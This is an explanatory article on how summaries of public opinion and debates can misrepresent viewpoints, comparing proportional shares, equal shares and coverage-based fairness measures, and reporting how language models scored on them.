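# Balanced representation of viewpoints in summaries of opinions and contested debates

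## How a summary of opinions can misrepresent them

Opinion summarisation condenses what many people think about something into a text short enough to read. The large number of online product reviews drove much of the early research. *Beyond Opinion Mining* (Amplayo, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into choosing which opinions to include and then turning them into readable text. It also counts average star ratings and tables of praised and criticised features as opinion summaries, but research has moved towards written text, which readers find easier to use.

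A written summary can be extractive, made of sentences copied from the input, or abstractive, made of new sentences. Copying keeps the original wording, but *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result tends to repeat itself and jump from one topic to the next. Copying also makes it hard to show how many people share an opinion, because each sentence comes from one person. An abstractive summary can say in one sentence that forty people hold an opinion, but it can also include an opinion that nobody expressed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually write abstractive summaries unless a user asks for quotations.

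Governments have become heavy users of opinion summaries. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), which tests Consult, a tool civil servants built to sort these responses by theme. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions on the water industry in about two hours for £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks, and that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. Researchers have also tried language models on parliamentary debates. Anybody can ask a chatbot or a search engine what people think about nuclear power or school uniforms. Three-quarters of online adults in the UK read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes, on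 all kinds of topics, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom cited in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026). Few of these readers will look up the original opinions.

Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a street to cars, and 100 people comment, each making one point. Seventy support the closure, 40 for safety and 30 for cleaner air. Thirty oppose it: 12 because of shop deliveries, 10 because bus journeys would take longer, 6 because of disabled access and 2 because ambulances might arrive late.

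### Four faults

A summary misrepresents opinions most plainly when it leaves a view out. If the council's summary never mentions ambulances, it omits the view of two residents. Makinson and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool lists themes from all the responses, then matches each response to the list. Both Consult and the human reviewers who checked its work could label a reason "Other" if it wasn't on the list. Consult used that label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Part of the gap arose because reviewers overlooked an existing theme or wanted somewhere to put negative responses. But they also recalled that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list before the tool condensed it. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason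 Given", so Consult could record someone who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

A summary can also state a view in a form its holders would reject. "Shopkeepers expect easier deliveries" reverses the meaning of the 12 delivery comments. Reversals are easy to spot once someone checks, but it is harder to catch a summariser merging varied opinions into a single sentiment, which Aghaebe and colleagues call "opinion smoothing". In the film reviews they worked with, critics flatly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40% of the films. If half the critics found a film gripping and half found it dull, a sentence calling the pacing "adequate" describes none of their opinions.

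In early 2026, a public dispute arose in Canada over whether a government summary had smoothed over disagreement. The innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had used language models, with human reviewers, to help summarise 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts and submissions from more than 11,300 members of the public. The law professor Michael Geist argued in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, but that the official text presented trust in AI as a settled common goal. Some experts also wanted the government to buy from Canadian AI firms instead of giving them grants, which they thought shielded firms from the market. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) presents grants and better procurement as complementary recommendations and omits this disagreement.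 However, Geist relied on ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the 32 reports, and those summaries could have the same faults. The ministry published the reports, so others can check his comparison.

A summary can also misrepresent opinions through prominence, the emphasis it gives each view through length, order and words such as "most" or "a few". "Some residents mentioned safety, while others worried about ambulances" is accurate, but it gives 2 people the same weight as 40. According to the Canadian summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but it gives no figure for how many did. The news site BetaKit therefore searched the public submissions for keywords. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. These figures are rough, since any submission containing the word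 "ethical" counted towards harms, whatever its author meant. Order can mislead even an attentive journalist. BetaKit took the early place of AI adoption in the official summary as a sign of its rank among people's concerns, but the ministry had followed the eight topics of its own questionnaire.

Counting alone can't establish which themes are most prominent, because someone has to decide what each comment is about. On one question in the Scottish test, Consult found the most common theme in 318 responses and the second most common in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a small difference because no theme on that question moved more than one place, but a minister who reads "the most common reason was" might not. The reviewers' judgments aren't perfectly reliable either. In an earlier test, two of them chose exactly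 the same themes for a response only 62% of the time.

The last fault is crediting a view to the wrong person, as when a summary attributes a complaint about deliveries to the bus company. This hardly matters when comments are anonymous, but it matters a great deal in a parliament, and common methods of scoring summaries barely detect it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, made up a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. They scored four summaries of it with BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79. One that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 and one that left out Ringo scored 0.71, while an accurate paraphrase in different words scored only 0.62.

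They tried to fix this by scoring one speaker at a time. A second language model extracts what the summary attributes to Paul, for example, and BERTScore compares that with what Paul actually said. On this test the swapped summary fell to 0.50 and the one without Ringo to 0.51, while the faithful one scored 0.77. The paraphrase scored 0.56, now slightly above both faulty summaries.

### What a summary is supposed to represent

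Calling any of these a fault assumes that the summary should faithfully represent someone or something, and researchers have made different choices about who or what that is. Cunningham and colleagues choose the speakers, so each member of the European Parliament who spoke should appear in the summary with the right opinion attributed to them.

Other researchers measure balance by social group. In *Fair Summarization*, Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) used tweets in White-aligned, Hispanic and African-American dialects of English. They pooled 30 tweets from each of two groups and had programs pick six as a summary, which counted as perfectly fair if three came from each group. But the tweets about Chicago include one on hamburger restaurants and one on the city's basketball team, and an even split by dialect doesn't show whether the summary represents the opinions in the pool.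 Gender, party and dialect are social attributes, labels on the author or the text, and people who share a label can disagree about other things.

The UK Department for Transport's tool for matching responses to themes was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The evaluators had worried in advance about responses in poor English or slang. If a tool misreads some people more often than others, readers can't tell that from a tally of the opinions it found.

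Opinions themselves have two natural units, the side and the viewpoint. A side is all the people who give the same overall answer, such as support or oppose. A viewpoint is a position together with the reason for it. The street example has two sides and six viewpoints, and the shopkeeper and the wheelchair user are on the same side but have different viewpoints. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the Consult tool, describes software that first sorts responses into agreement and disagreement, then extracts themes, then strips the themes of any wording that implies a stance. A theme called "bus journeys" would include both people who fear slower buses and anyone who expects faster ones, so an analyst needs the theme and the side together to recover the viewpoint.

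Whether a summary counts people or viewpoints also matters. If a thousand people send copies of the same campaign letter, they express one viewpoint. The Independent Water Commission, whose 50,000 submissions Consult sorted, received campaign surveys that greatly increased the number of answers to certain questions. In its *interim summary of responses*, the commission merged those answers into the main analysis where the questions matched, and marked where they had increased the total.

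### Reporting a view and asserting it

"Twelve residents oppose the closure because they expect trouble with deliveries" reports an opinion, and it is true if 12 residents wrote that, even if deliveries would go well. "The closure will disrupt deliveries" is a claim about the street. No number of comments can establish it, so the council would need to do a traffic study or ask the delivery firms. Two residents worry about ambulances and 40 expect a safer street, but these counts don't show whether either group is right.

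Summaries can easily turn reported opinions into statements of fact. Most sentences in the Canadian document attribute the views they report ("respondents called for", "many warned"). But the section on infrastructure opens with "Canada faces significant gaps in AI infrastructure", and a reader cannot tell whether respondents wrote this or the ministry, ISED, found it. The choice of verb can also present an opinion as fact. When ISED writes that respondents "noted" that marginalised groups are under-represented in AI, "noted" implies that this is true, as "claimed" or "believed" would not. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a shorter summary of the consultation, presents the themes as a list of instructions, such as to build computing infrastructure under Canadian control, without attributing them to anyone.

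A report can misstate whose views it describes even when it attributes them to "respondents". People choose whether to answer a consultation, so those who do may not represent the wider public. BetaKit used the share of submissions that contained certain words to say what "Canadians" are concerned about, which its count cannot support. Similarly, the 100 comments show what 100 residents wrote, which may differ from what the town thinks.

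### How a language model learns what people prefer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. This makes it fluent, but doesn't ensure that it gives the answers people want. So developers have the model write two answers to the same request, ask a person to mark the better one, and repeat this for a great many pairs. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people tended to pick. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward model replaces the human judges at this stage because they could never read that many answers.

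Training a language model with a reward model doesn't require anyone to define a balanced summary. If the judges like tidy summaries that show a clear majority, the reward model will tend to score such summaries highly, and the language model will tend to produce them.

Something close to a reward model for opinion summaries already exists. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 4,500 people to write their own opinion on one of ten public questions. Each person then read a summary of other people's opinions and rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented their own, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained a small model to predict these judgements. Its scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they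 leave much of the human judgement unexplained. The best general-purpose language model in that comparison reached about 0.20. The researchers used their model to compare 18 summarising systems but did not train any of them on its scores, which would have made it a reward model.

Their scorer uses both the summary and the person's own opinion, so the same text can score well for a resident who wants the street closed and badly for one who doesn't. An ordinary reward model uses only the request and the answer, so it gives the same score for everyone.

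### Two summaries of one street

Two people at the council each summarise the 100 comments. Summary A has ten sentences, divided among the points according to how many comments made each one. Summary B has six sentences, one for each point raised.

| Point | Side | Comments | Sentences in A | Sentences in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Support | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleaner air | Support | 30 | 3 | 1 |
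| Shop deliveries | Oppose | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Longer bus journeys | Oppose | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Disabled access | Oppose | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed ambulances | Oppose | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 100 | 10 | 6 |

It is not obvious which summary is fairer, even if every sentence in both is accurate and neither contains a figure or a word like "most". Seven of the ten sentences in A favour the closure, as do 70 of the 100 residents, but a councillor who reads it won't learn about the ambulances. B mentions the ambulances, but it has four sentences against the closure and two in favour, although residents supported the closure by more than two to one.

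## Proportional and equal shares of a summary

Summaries A and B follow the two oldest standards for dividing a summary among groups. Summary A uses proportional shares, which give each group the same fraction of the summary as it wrote of the input. Summary B uses equal shares, which give every group the same fraction whatever its size, and applies them to the six viewpoints. If the council gave equal shares to the two sides instead, supporters of the closure would get 50% of the text, compared with 70% under proportional shares.

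Researchers still use both standards. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, write that a fair model should represent groups "equally or proportionally to their population". *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, reports a separate score for each standard.

### From similar quality to a fair share

In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), Dash, Shandilya and colleagues applied both standards to text summarisation, drawing on political philosophy and employment law. They studied extractive programs, which chose 50 tweets to represent hundreds or thousands. Readers mostly see only the chosen tweets, so a group whose tweets are left out loses much of its audience.

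They used three sets of tweets. The first had 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. The second had 488 about the #MeToo movement, 56% by women. The third had 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election; 62% favoured the Republican side, 31% the Democratic side and 7% neither.

Dash and colleagues argue that every group should have an equal opportunity to appear in a summary, and therefore a fair share of it, because the groups wrote equally well and said different things. If one group had written worse, a program might have good reason to choose fewer of its tweets. To compare quality, they counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each tweet, and checked how much of its wording appeared in summaries that three people had written. Men's tweets about Claritin averaged 8.2 of these words and women's 8.6, and the overlap scores were 0.22 for men and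 0.20 for women. If the groups had all said the same things, tweets from any one group would have been enough. The three people who had written the summaries reported that the groups mostly said different things. Women, for example, criticised Claritin much more than men did.

These are weak measures of quality, because a false tweet can contain as many nouns as a true one. The argument also doesn't establish what a fair share is. If all the tweets are equally good, there is no reason to prefer any of them, and giving each the same chance of selection produces proportional shares on average. Justifying equal shares requires the further premise that the groups themselves have equal standing. Dash and colleagues base this on the philosophical principle that people or groups who are equal in some relevant respect deserve equal treatment. They don't recommend one standard over the other, and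 expect different uses to need different standards.

They also define a looser version of proportional shares, taken from a rule that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. Each group's rate is the number of its tweets chosen for the summary divided by the number it wrote. A summary has "no adverse impact" if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest rate.

Dash and colleagues ran eight existing programs on the tweets, and none met either main standard on all three sets. In the #MeToo set, women's proportional share was 28 of the 50 places, but one program gave them 34 and another gave them 20. In the election set, one program selected no neutral tweets.

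Their own program, FairSumm, enforces the shares as it selects tweets. It scores a set of tweets by how similar they are to the whole collection, and adds a bonus for variety. For the bonus, it sorts the tweets into clusters with similar content, adds up the value of the chosen tweets in each cluster and takes the square root of each total. If every tweet has a value of 1, the first from a cluster adds 1 to the bonus and the second adds only 0.41, so a tweet on a new subject tends to raise the score more than a repeat. FairSumm also caps the number of tweets from each group. For equal shares of a 50-tweet summary of #MeToo, it allows 25 by women and 25 by men. It first accepts only tweets that would raise the score a great deal, then lowers this threshold in steps to fill the remaining places.

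FairSumm can follow either standard if the user changes the caps. With equal shares, its election summary had 17 pro-Republican, 17 pro-Democratic and 16 neutral tweets. With proportional shares, it had 31, 15 and 4. The caps didn't lower its scores on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with human-written ones. FairSumm scored 0.47 with equal shares, 0.49 with proportional shares and 0.46 with no caps. However, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues showed in *Fairness for Whom?* (2020) that ROUGE is a poor guide to balance. An election summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about as well as one with six of each.

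### When a group disagrees within itself

Giving a group a fair share of a summary represents its members' opinions fairly only if they agree with each other. Suppose the council's summary has seven sentences about safety and three about deliveries. The two sides get exactly proportional shares, but the summary leaves out cleaner air, bus journeys, disabled access and ambulances, which were the concerns of 48 of the 100 residents. Equal shares don't help, because five sentences on safety and five on deliveries would leave out the same 48 people's concerns.

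Dash and colleagues recognise this problem. They point out that if everyone in one group holds the same opinion and the members of another hold many, equal numbers of tweets will repeat the first group's opinion and omit some of the second's. The women in their #MeToo data also disagree with one another. One tweet urges readers to choose not to be a victim, while another complains that too many victims go unheard, and a program could fill its quota for women with either kind alone.

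Labels can also be wrong or missing. Dash and colleagues collected 3,982 distinct #MeToo tweets, but kept only the 488 for which all three annotators were sure that a man or a woman had written them. When they deliberately mislabelled 30% of these, FairSumm's summaries contained an average of 29 tweets by women and 21 by men, instead of the intended 25 of each.

Shandilya and colleagues tested whether readers judge a summary's fairness by each group's share of it. Six people read 50 tweets about the election and 50 about #MeToo, and listed the opinions they found. They then rated 15-tweet summaries that the researchers had made with FairSumm, ranging from entirely one group's tweets to entirely the other's. The readers saw only the text of the tweets. On the election, their ratings followed the party split, and most called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the more even ones very fair.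 On #MeToo, their ratings did not correlate with the split between men and women. Of the reasons they gave for these ratings, 68.9% concerned how well the summary represented ideas.

The difference between the two sets of labels can explain this result. Annotators had labelled each election tweet by the candidate it supported or attacked, so the groups were sides in the election. The #MeToo labels recorded the author's gender, which readers apparently couldn't infer from the text. Six readers aged 18 to 30 are too few to show how people in general judge summaries, but regardless of their judgments, a quota for women doesn't determine which women's opinions appear.

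According to Aghaebe and colleagues, early fairness research mostly checked social attributes, and more recent work has begun to check opinions too. Grouping comments by viewpoint avoids using gender or party as a stand-in for opinion, but it creates more groups.

### Tracing rewritten words to their sources

Shares are easy to count in an extractive summary, because every copied tweet has an author. In an abstractive summary, a sentence such as "many people found the drug effective" might reflect men's tweets, women's tweets or both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, developed ways to estimate the shares and used them to test nine language models. They call proportional shares "ratio fairness" and equal shares "equal fairness". Their method also allows any other target, but they scored the models on ratio fairness because they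 believe a summary should keep the distribution of its source.

They combined six datasets into a collection called PerspectiveSumm. It includes the Claritin tweets, grouped by gender; the election tweets, grouped by party; Yelp reviews of businesses, grouped by sentiment; and Amazon product reviews, grouped by star rating. The other two datasets are transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings and of public debates, in which each speaker counts as a group.

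A group's share of the input is its share of the words, which can differ from its share of the people. If the 30 opponents of the street closure wrote comments twice as long as the supporters', they would have written 46% of the words, and ratio fairness would give them 46% of the summary.

Zhang and colleagues estimated each group's share of the summary by averaging the results of three methods. The simplest looks up each word of the summary in each group's text, and a word that both groups used counts for both. The other two compare the whole summary with each group's text, one using BERTScore and the other a similar measure, BARTScore, and convert the scores into shares. The researchers tuned the conversion to match the shares found by people who had traced the facts in some summaries by hand. On the Claritin tweets, the tuned BARTScore shares correlated with the human ones at about 0.91.

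They then compare the shares in two ways. Let *p* be a group's share of the input and *q* its share of the summary. A summary counts as unfair if *q* is less than 0.8 × *p* for at least one group, and the Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries that are unfair. The 0.8 is a tolerance, which users can set higher or lower. The Unfair Error Rate measures how far groups fall short on average. For *r* groups, it is

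(1/*r*) × the sum over all groups of max(0, *p* − *q*).

A group with more than its share adds zero to this sum, since its surplus already shows up as a shortfall for other groups.

If all sentences in the street example are equally long, Summary A matches the 70/30 split of the comments. Summary B gives supporters two of its six sentences, or 0.33. This is below 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so B counts as unfair, and its Unfair Error Rate is (0.70 − 0.33) / 2 = 0.18. A summary with five sentences for each side would also count as unfair, because 0.50 is below 0.56. The table also shows the results when the target is equal shares for both sides.

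| Sentences for and against | Proportional target | Error rate | Equal target | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 (Summary A) | Fair | 0 | Unfair | 0.10 |
| 2 and 4 (Summary B) | Unfair | 0.18 | Unfair | 0.08 |
| 5 and 5 | Unfair | 0.10 | Fair | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | Fair | 0.05 | Fair | 0.05 |

A summary with six sentences for the closure and four against passes both tests. With this tolerance, some split between two sides will pass both as long as the majority is no larger than 75%. The hiring rule that Dash and colleagues borrowed also uses 80%, but it is stricter here. Six sentences for 70 supporters is 0.086 per person and four for 30 opponents is 0.133, so the supporters' rate is only 64% of the opponents'.

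### How the models of 2023 scored

GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote unfair summaries about 75% of the time on Amazon reviews, 66% on the Claritin tweets and 39% on Yelp. It did no better overall than the older GPT-3.5, whose rates were 76%, 64% and 39%. These results are dated, since all nine models tested are from 2023 or earlier. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, later found that GPT-4o with a plain prompt wrote unfair summaries about 55% of the time. Their test had only two groups, which makes it easier to pass than the Amazon test with five, so the lower figure isn't evidence of progress.

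The rates also depend heavily on the method of tracing words. For GPT-4 on Yelp, Zhang and colleagues got 20% by looking up single words, 37% with BERTScore and 61% with BARTScore. When they scored fake summaries made of five tweets by men, looking up words gave the lowest unfairness scores of the three methods, because women had used many of the same words. The 75% for Amazon is an average of three figures between 60% and 92%, so it is only a rough estimate.

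Zhang and colleagues scored about 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews. These were less fair than GPT-3.5's in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered both datasets, both error measures and all three ways of tracing words. The three exceptions all used BARTScore. With BERTScore, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 77% of GPT-3.5's. One human summary left out all the negative reviews.

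This could mean that people are poor at keeping proportions, or that they have other aims. For example, someone who summarises reviews for shoppers may leave out an untypical one on purpose, which would count as a fault in the test.

### Many groups and little text

A summary fails the binary test if even one group falls short, so each extra group adds another chance of failing. Each Amazon summary covers eight reviews, with up to five different ratings. If only one of the eight reviews gave three stars, and it was of average length, that rating has 12.5% of the input and needs at least 10% of the summary, or five words in fifty. The court hearings had three to ten speakers, and GPT-4's unfair rate on them was 97%. One model, Claude Instant, could read whole transcripts at once, and its unfair rate was 99% on the hearings and 100% on the debates.

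The Unfair Error Rate divides the groups' combined shortfall by the number of groups. Because the combined shortfall can't exceed 100% of the summary, the highest possible score is 50% with two groups and 10% with ten. Claude Instant's rates of only about 2% on these transcripts therefore don't show that its summaries were nearly proportional. Comparing datasets by this measure can also be misleading. GPT-4 scored 9.9% on the Claritin tweets and 5.5% on the Amazon reviews, but multiplying by the number of groups gives a total shortfall of about 20% of the text for Claritin and 27% for Amazon.

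The street example shows how hard the binary test can be to pass. If the six viewpoints are the groups, Summary A fails because it never mentions ambulances, although its Unfair Error Rate is below 0.01. No other summary with ten whole sentences could pass either. Safety would need at least 3.2 sentences, rounded up to four, and cleaner air at least 2.4, rounded up to three. The other four viewpoints need at least one each, for a total of eleven. The shortest summary that passes has twelve sentences. A model can therefore have a binary rate near 100% whether its summaries omit half the speakers or only those who don't fit.

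### The case for proportional shares

Proportional shares give each person the same weight. If all 100 residents have an equal claim on a councillor's attention, and attention depends on space, then each should get a hundredth of the text, so the 70 supporters should get 70% of it.

They also help readers judge how common each view is, since readers who see no figures may judge by how much space each view gets. *WARP* (2026), which studies AI answers about what a community thinks, includes an evaluation where a language model picks the fairer of two answers. One version of the model's instructions calls giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority "MISLEADING, even if well-intentioned".

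Proportional shares also prevent anyone from changing a side's share by redrawing the groups. The opponents get 30% in total whether the council treats them as one group or divides them into four.

The strongest objection to proportional shares is that small groups disappear. In a ten-sentence summary, the two residents who worry about ambulances would get a fifth of a sentence, which in practice means none. The supporters would get four sentences on safety, although one sentence can represent all 40 people who raised it, a point that *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) builds into its measures. A councillor probably learns more from the first mention of ambulances than from the fourth sentence about safety.

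A defender of strict proportion can reply that a viewpoint doesn't always need a whole sentence. Two per cent of a 200-word summary is four words, which is enough for "ambulances might arrive late". This reply is weaker for the six residents concerned about disabled access, who get 12 words to explain which entrances they use and why they can't park further away. The council could guarantee every viewpoint a full sentence, but the shares would no longer be strictly proportional.

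### The case for equal shares

The argument for equal shares is based on the positions in a debate rather than the number of people who hold them. In the public debates in PerspectiveSumm, teams of two or three experts argue for and against a motion and try to win over an audience. A reader who wants to make up their own mind needs to understand both cases, and the less popular one may take just as long to explain. So does a councillor who already knows that residents favour the closure by 70 to 30 and now wants to hear the reasons. Equal shares also guarantee a small group enough space for an argument, where proportional shares might allow it only a mention.

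If every speaker gets the same space in a summary, a party with twice as many speakers gets twice as much, so equal shares for speakers are proportional shares for parties. A writer can't give both speakers and parties equal shares unless every party has the same number of speakers. Asking a language model for equality may not produce it. Cunningham and colleagues wanted summaries of European Parliament debates to represent speakers equally well whatever their party, language or place in the order of speaking, but telling models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't remove the differences they had found.

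This dependence on units is also the most serious objection to equal shares, because whoever draws up the categories can change the balance without any resident changing their mind. If the groups are the two sides, opponents of the street closure get 50% of the summary. If the groups are the six viewpoints, opponents get 67%. If an official combines slower buses and late ambulances into a single viewpoint called "delays", there are five viewpoints and opponents get 60%.

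Very small groups can also get a lot of space per person. In Dash and colleagues' equal-shares summary of the election tweets, 153 neutral tweets got 16 places and 1,309 pro-Republican tweets got 17, so a neutral tweet was about eight times as likely to appear as a pro-Republican one.

Equal shares are easier to defend when the question itself fixes the groups. A debate has a motion, and a consultation may ask people whether they support or oppose a plan, so an official has little freedom to invent a third side. But someone always has to sort viewpoints into groups. To avoid giving a false impression of popularity, the summary can open by stating that 70 of the 100 residents support the closure and then give each side half of the remaining space. Equal space can still make a badly supported claim look as credible as a well-supported one.

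## Coverage as a count of the people a summary speaks for

Proportional and equal shares both measure how much text each group gets. But one sentence about safety can represent all 40 residents who raised it, and three more sentences on safety would add nobody new. This suggests counting the people whose opinions a summary reflects instead of the words it gives them.

Opinions repeat, at least when people write briefly. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) asked a professional debater to write up to seven points for each side of 28 controversial topics. The debater had not seen the roughly 6,500 short arguments that crowd workers had written on those topics, yet annotators matched 72.5% of the arguments to at least one point. Sixty-one arguments for banning homeschooling matched one point, that mainstream schools are essential for social skills. The annotators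 were too divided to decide on another 22.8% of the arguments. The arguments had strict length limits, and long consultation responses may not reduce to a few points so easily.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to proportional shares because of this repetition. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* gives an example in which two-thirds of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third are spread evenly over four topics. One summary keeps the two-to-one split but mentions the same positive topic twice. The researchers prefer another that avoids the repeat and covers a similar proportion of what each group wrote.

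A simple alternative is to count how many people support each sentence. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) scores a summary by the average fraction of reviews that support each of its sentences. A sentence scores zero if it repeats an earlier one or is trivial, such as "It is a shoe" in a summary of shoe reviews. Human-written summaries of eight reviews scored 0.22 to 0.24, not far above the 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random.

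This score measures popularity, not balance. Summary B would score 0.17, but its sentence about safety alone would score 0.40, because dropping the less common viewpoints raises the average. To detect imbalance, a measure has to compare how well the summary covers different groups.

### How Equal Coverage works

Equal Coverage is Li and colleagues' measure for a single summary. They want a comment to have the same chance of being reflected in the summary regardless of its author's group.

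To begin the calculation, the researchers use GPT-3.5 to split the summary into simple sentences with one fact each. Their instructions include an example that splits a sentence about an American vice-presidential debate into separate sentences about Mike Pence winning, his calm demeanour and his debating skills. GPT-3.5 also removes phrases such as "the articles highlighted", and a filter then drops sentences that mean much the same as another.

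Next, an entailment model estimates the probability that each comment implies each remaining sentence. "Lorries won't be able to reach my shop" should get a high probability of implying "The closure will disrupt deliveries" and a low probability of implying "The closure will make the street safer". For long documents, the researchers test chunks of up to 100 words separately and keep the highest probability.

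The average of these probabilities, over all comments and all sentences, is the overall coverage, *p*. Averaging over the comments of one group *k* gives that group's coverage, *pₖ*. With *K* groups, Equal Coverage is

(1/*K*) × the sum over all groups of |*p* − *pₖ*|.

A score of 0 means that the summary covers all groups equally, and higher scores are less fair.

In the street closure example, suppose the entailment model makes no mistakes and each comment supports only the sentences about its own point. Every comment then supports one of the six sentences in Summary B. Coverage is therefore 0.167 for supporters, for opponents and overall, and B scores 0.

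In Summary A, a comment about safety supports four of the ten sentences and one about cleaner air supports three. Comments about deliveries, buses and disabled access support one each, and those about ambulances support none.

- Supporters: (40 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.3) / 70 = 0.357
- Opponents: (28 × 0.1 + 2 × 0) / 30 = 0.093
- Overall: (25 + 2.8) / 100 = 0.278

The supporters' coverage is 0.079 above the overall figure and the opponents' is 0.185 below it, so A scores about 0.13. When the target was proportional shares, A had an error rate of 0 and B had 0.18, so the two standards rank the summaries in opposite orders.

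Equal Coverage gives every comment the same chance of being covered, so a larger group can get more of the text than it would under the equal-share standard. If all 100 residents had made different points, a ten-sentence summary would need seven sentences from supporters and three from opponents to score 0, the same split that proportional shares require. Equal Coverage differs from proportional shares only when people repeat each other's points.

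### Leaning the same way every time

A summariser can slightly favour the same group in every summary. No single summary looks very unfair, but someone who reads hundreds of them gets a distorted picture. Averaging the Equal Coverage scores doesn't reveal this bias, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference.

Suppose two programs each summarise ten consultations, each with equal numbers of supporters and opponents. In every summary, one side's coverage is 0.02 above the average and the other's is 0.02 below it, so both programs have an average Equal Coverage score of 0.02. But the first program favours supporters in all ten summaries, while the second favours each side in five.

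Li and colleagues designed a second measure, Coverage Parity, to tell such programs apart. For each document, they subtract the average coverage in its set from the document's own coverage. They then average these differences for each group across the whole collection, keeping the signs so leans in opposite directions cancel out. Coverage Parity is the average of the groups' results, ignoring their signs. The first program scores 0.02 and the second scores 0.

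Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) later trained models on these scores in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*. They express both measures using the same differences, which Equal Coverage averages within one summary and Coverage Parity averages across many.

Coverage Parity can mislead if one group dominates more of the input sets than another. On Amazon reviews, almost all the models gave extra coverage to whichever sentiment was most common in the input. Llama 2 70B, for example, covered negative reviews 0.023 more than average when they were in the majority, and 0.049 less when positive ones were. A collection of mostly negative sets could therefore make such a model look biased towards negative reviews, so the researchers chose their test sets so that each group dominated equally often.

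### Thirteen models, five datasets

The researchers tested thirteen language models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Claude. The models summarised 300 sets of documents from each of five datasets, using 50 words for reviews or tweets and 100 words for news articles. The sets ranged in size from four articles to 30 tweets.

The table shows which group had the most coverage relative to the average and which had the least. The last column gives the range of Coverage Parity scores.

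| Dataset | Most overrepresented | Most underrepresented | Coverage Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative (all 13 models) | Positive (11), neutral (2) | 0.008–0.022 |
| Political tweets | Left (all 13) | Centre (all 13) | 0.003–0.007 |
| Political news | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (all 13) | 0.010–0.023 |
| Tweets for or against a target | Support (all 13) | Against (all 13) | 0.002–0.011 |
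| News for or against a claim | Against (all 13) | Support (all 13) | 0.002–0.037 |

The leans are small, at most about four percentage points of coverage, and the smallest could be chance. Their consistency across the thirteen models is more striking, although the models summarised the same documents, so their results aren't fully independent. The measure itself doesn't produce this pattern, since three older summarisers leaned the other way. COOP, a review summariser, overrepresented positive reviews, and two news summarisers favoured articles supporting a claim, whereas all thirteen language models favoured articles against it.

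The models favoured left-leaning tweets but underrepresented left-leaning news, so none of them has a consistent political lean in these results. A correction that gave conservative sources more room might improve the tweet summaries but make the news summaries worse.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* also tested thirteen open models, most of them newer, on political news. They underrepresented centrist perspectives and overrepresented partisan ones, which matches the tweet result above but not the news result. However, that comparison relied on shares of text estimated with a classifier of political language, and on article labels based on each publisher's general leaning. A centrist newspaper can publish a partisan article, so some labels may be wrong.

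The two studies' findings on model size also differ. Li and colleagues found that the larger models in a family were usually fairer, though not in every family. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the medium-sized models had the best balance of scores. For example, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did better than the 27-billion-parameter version. The studies used different models, articles and measures, so neither result establishes a general rule about size.

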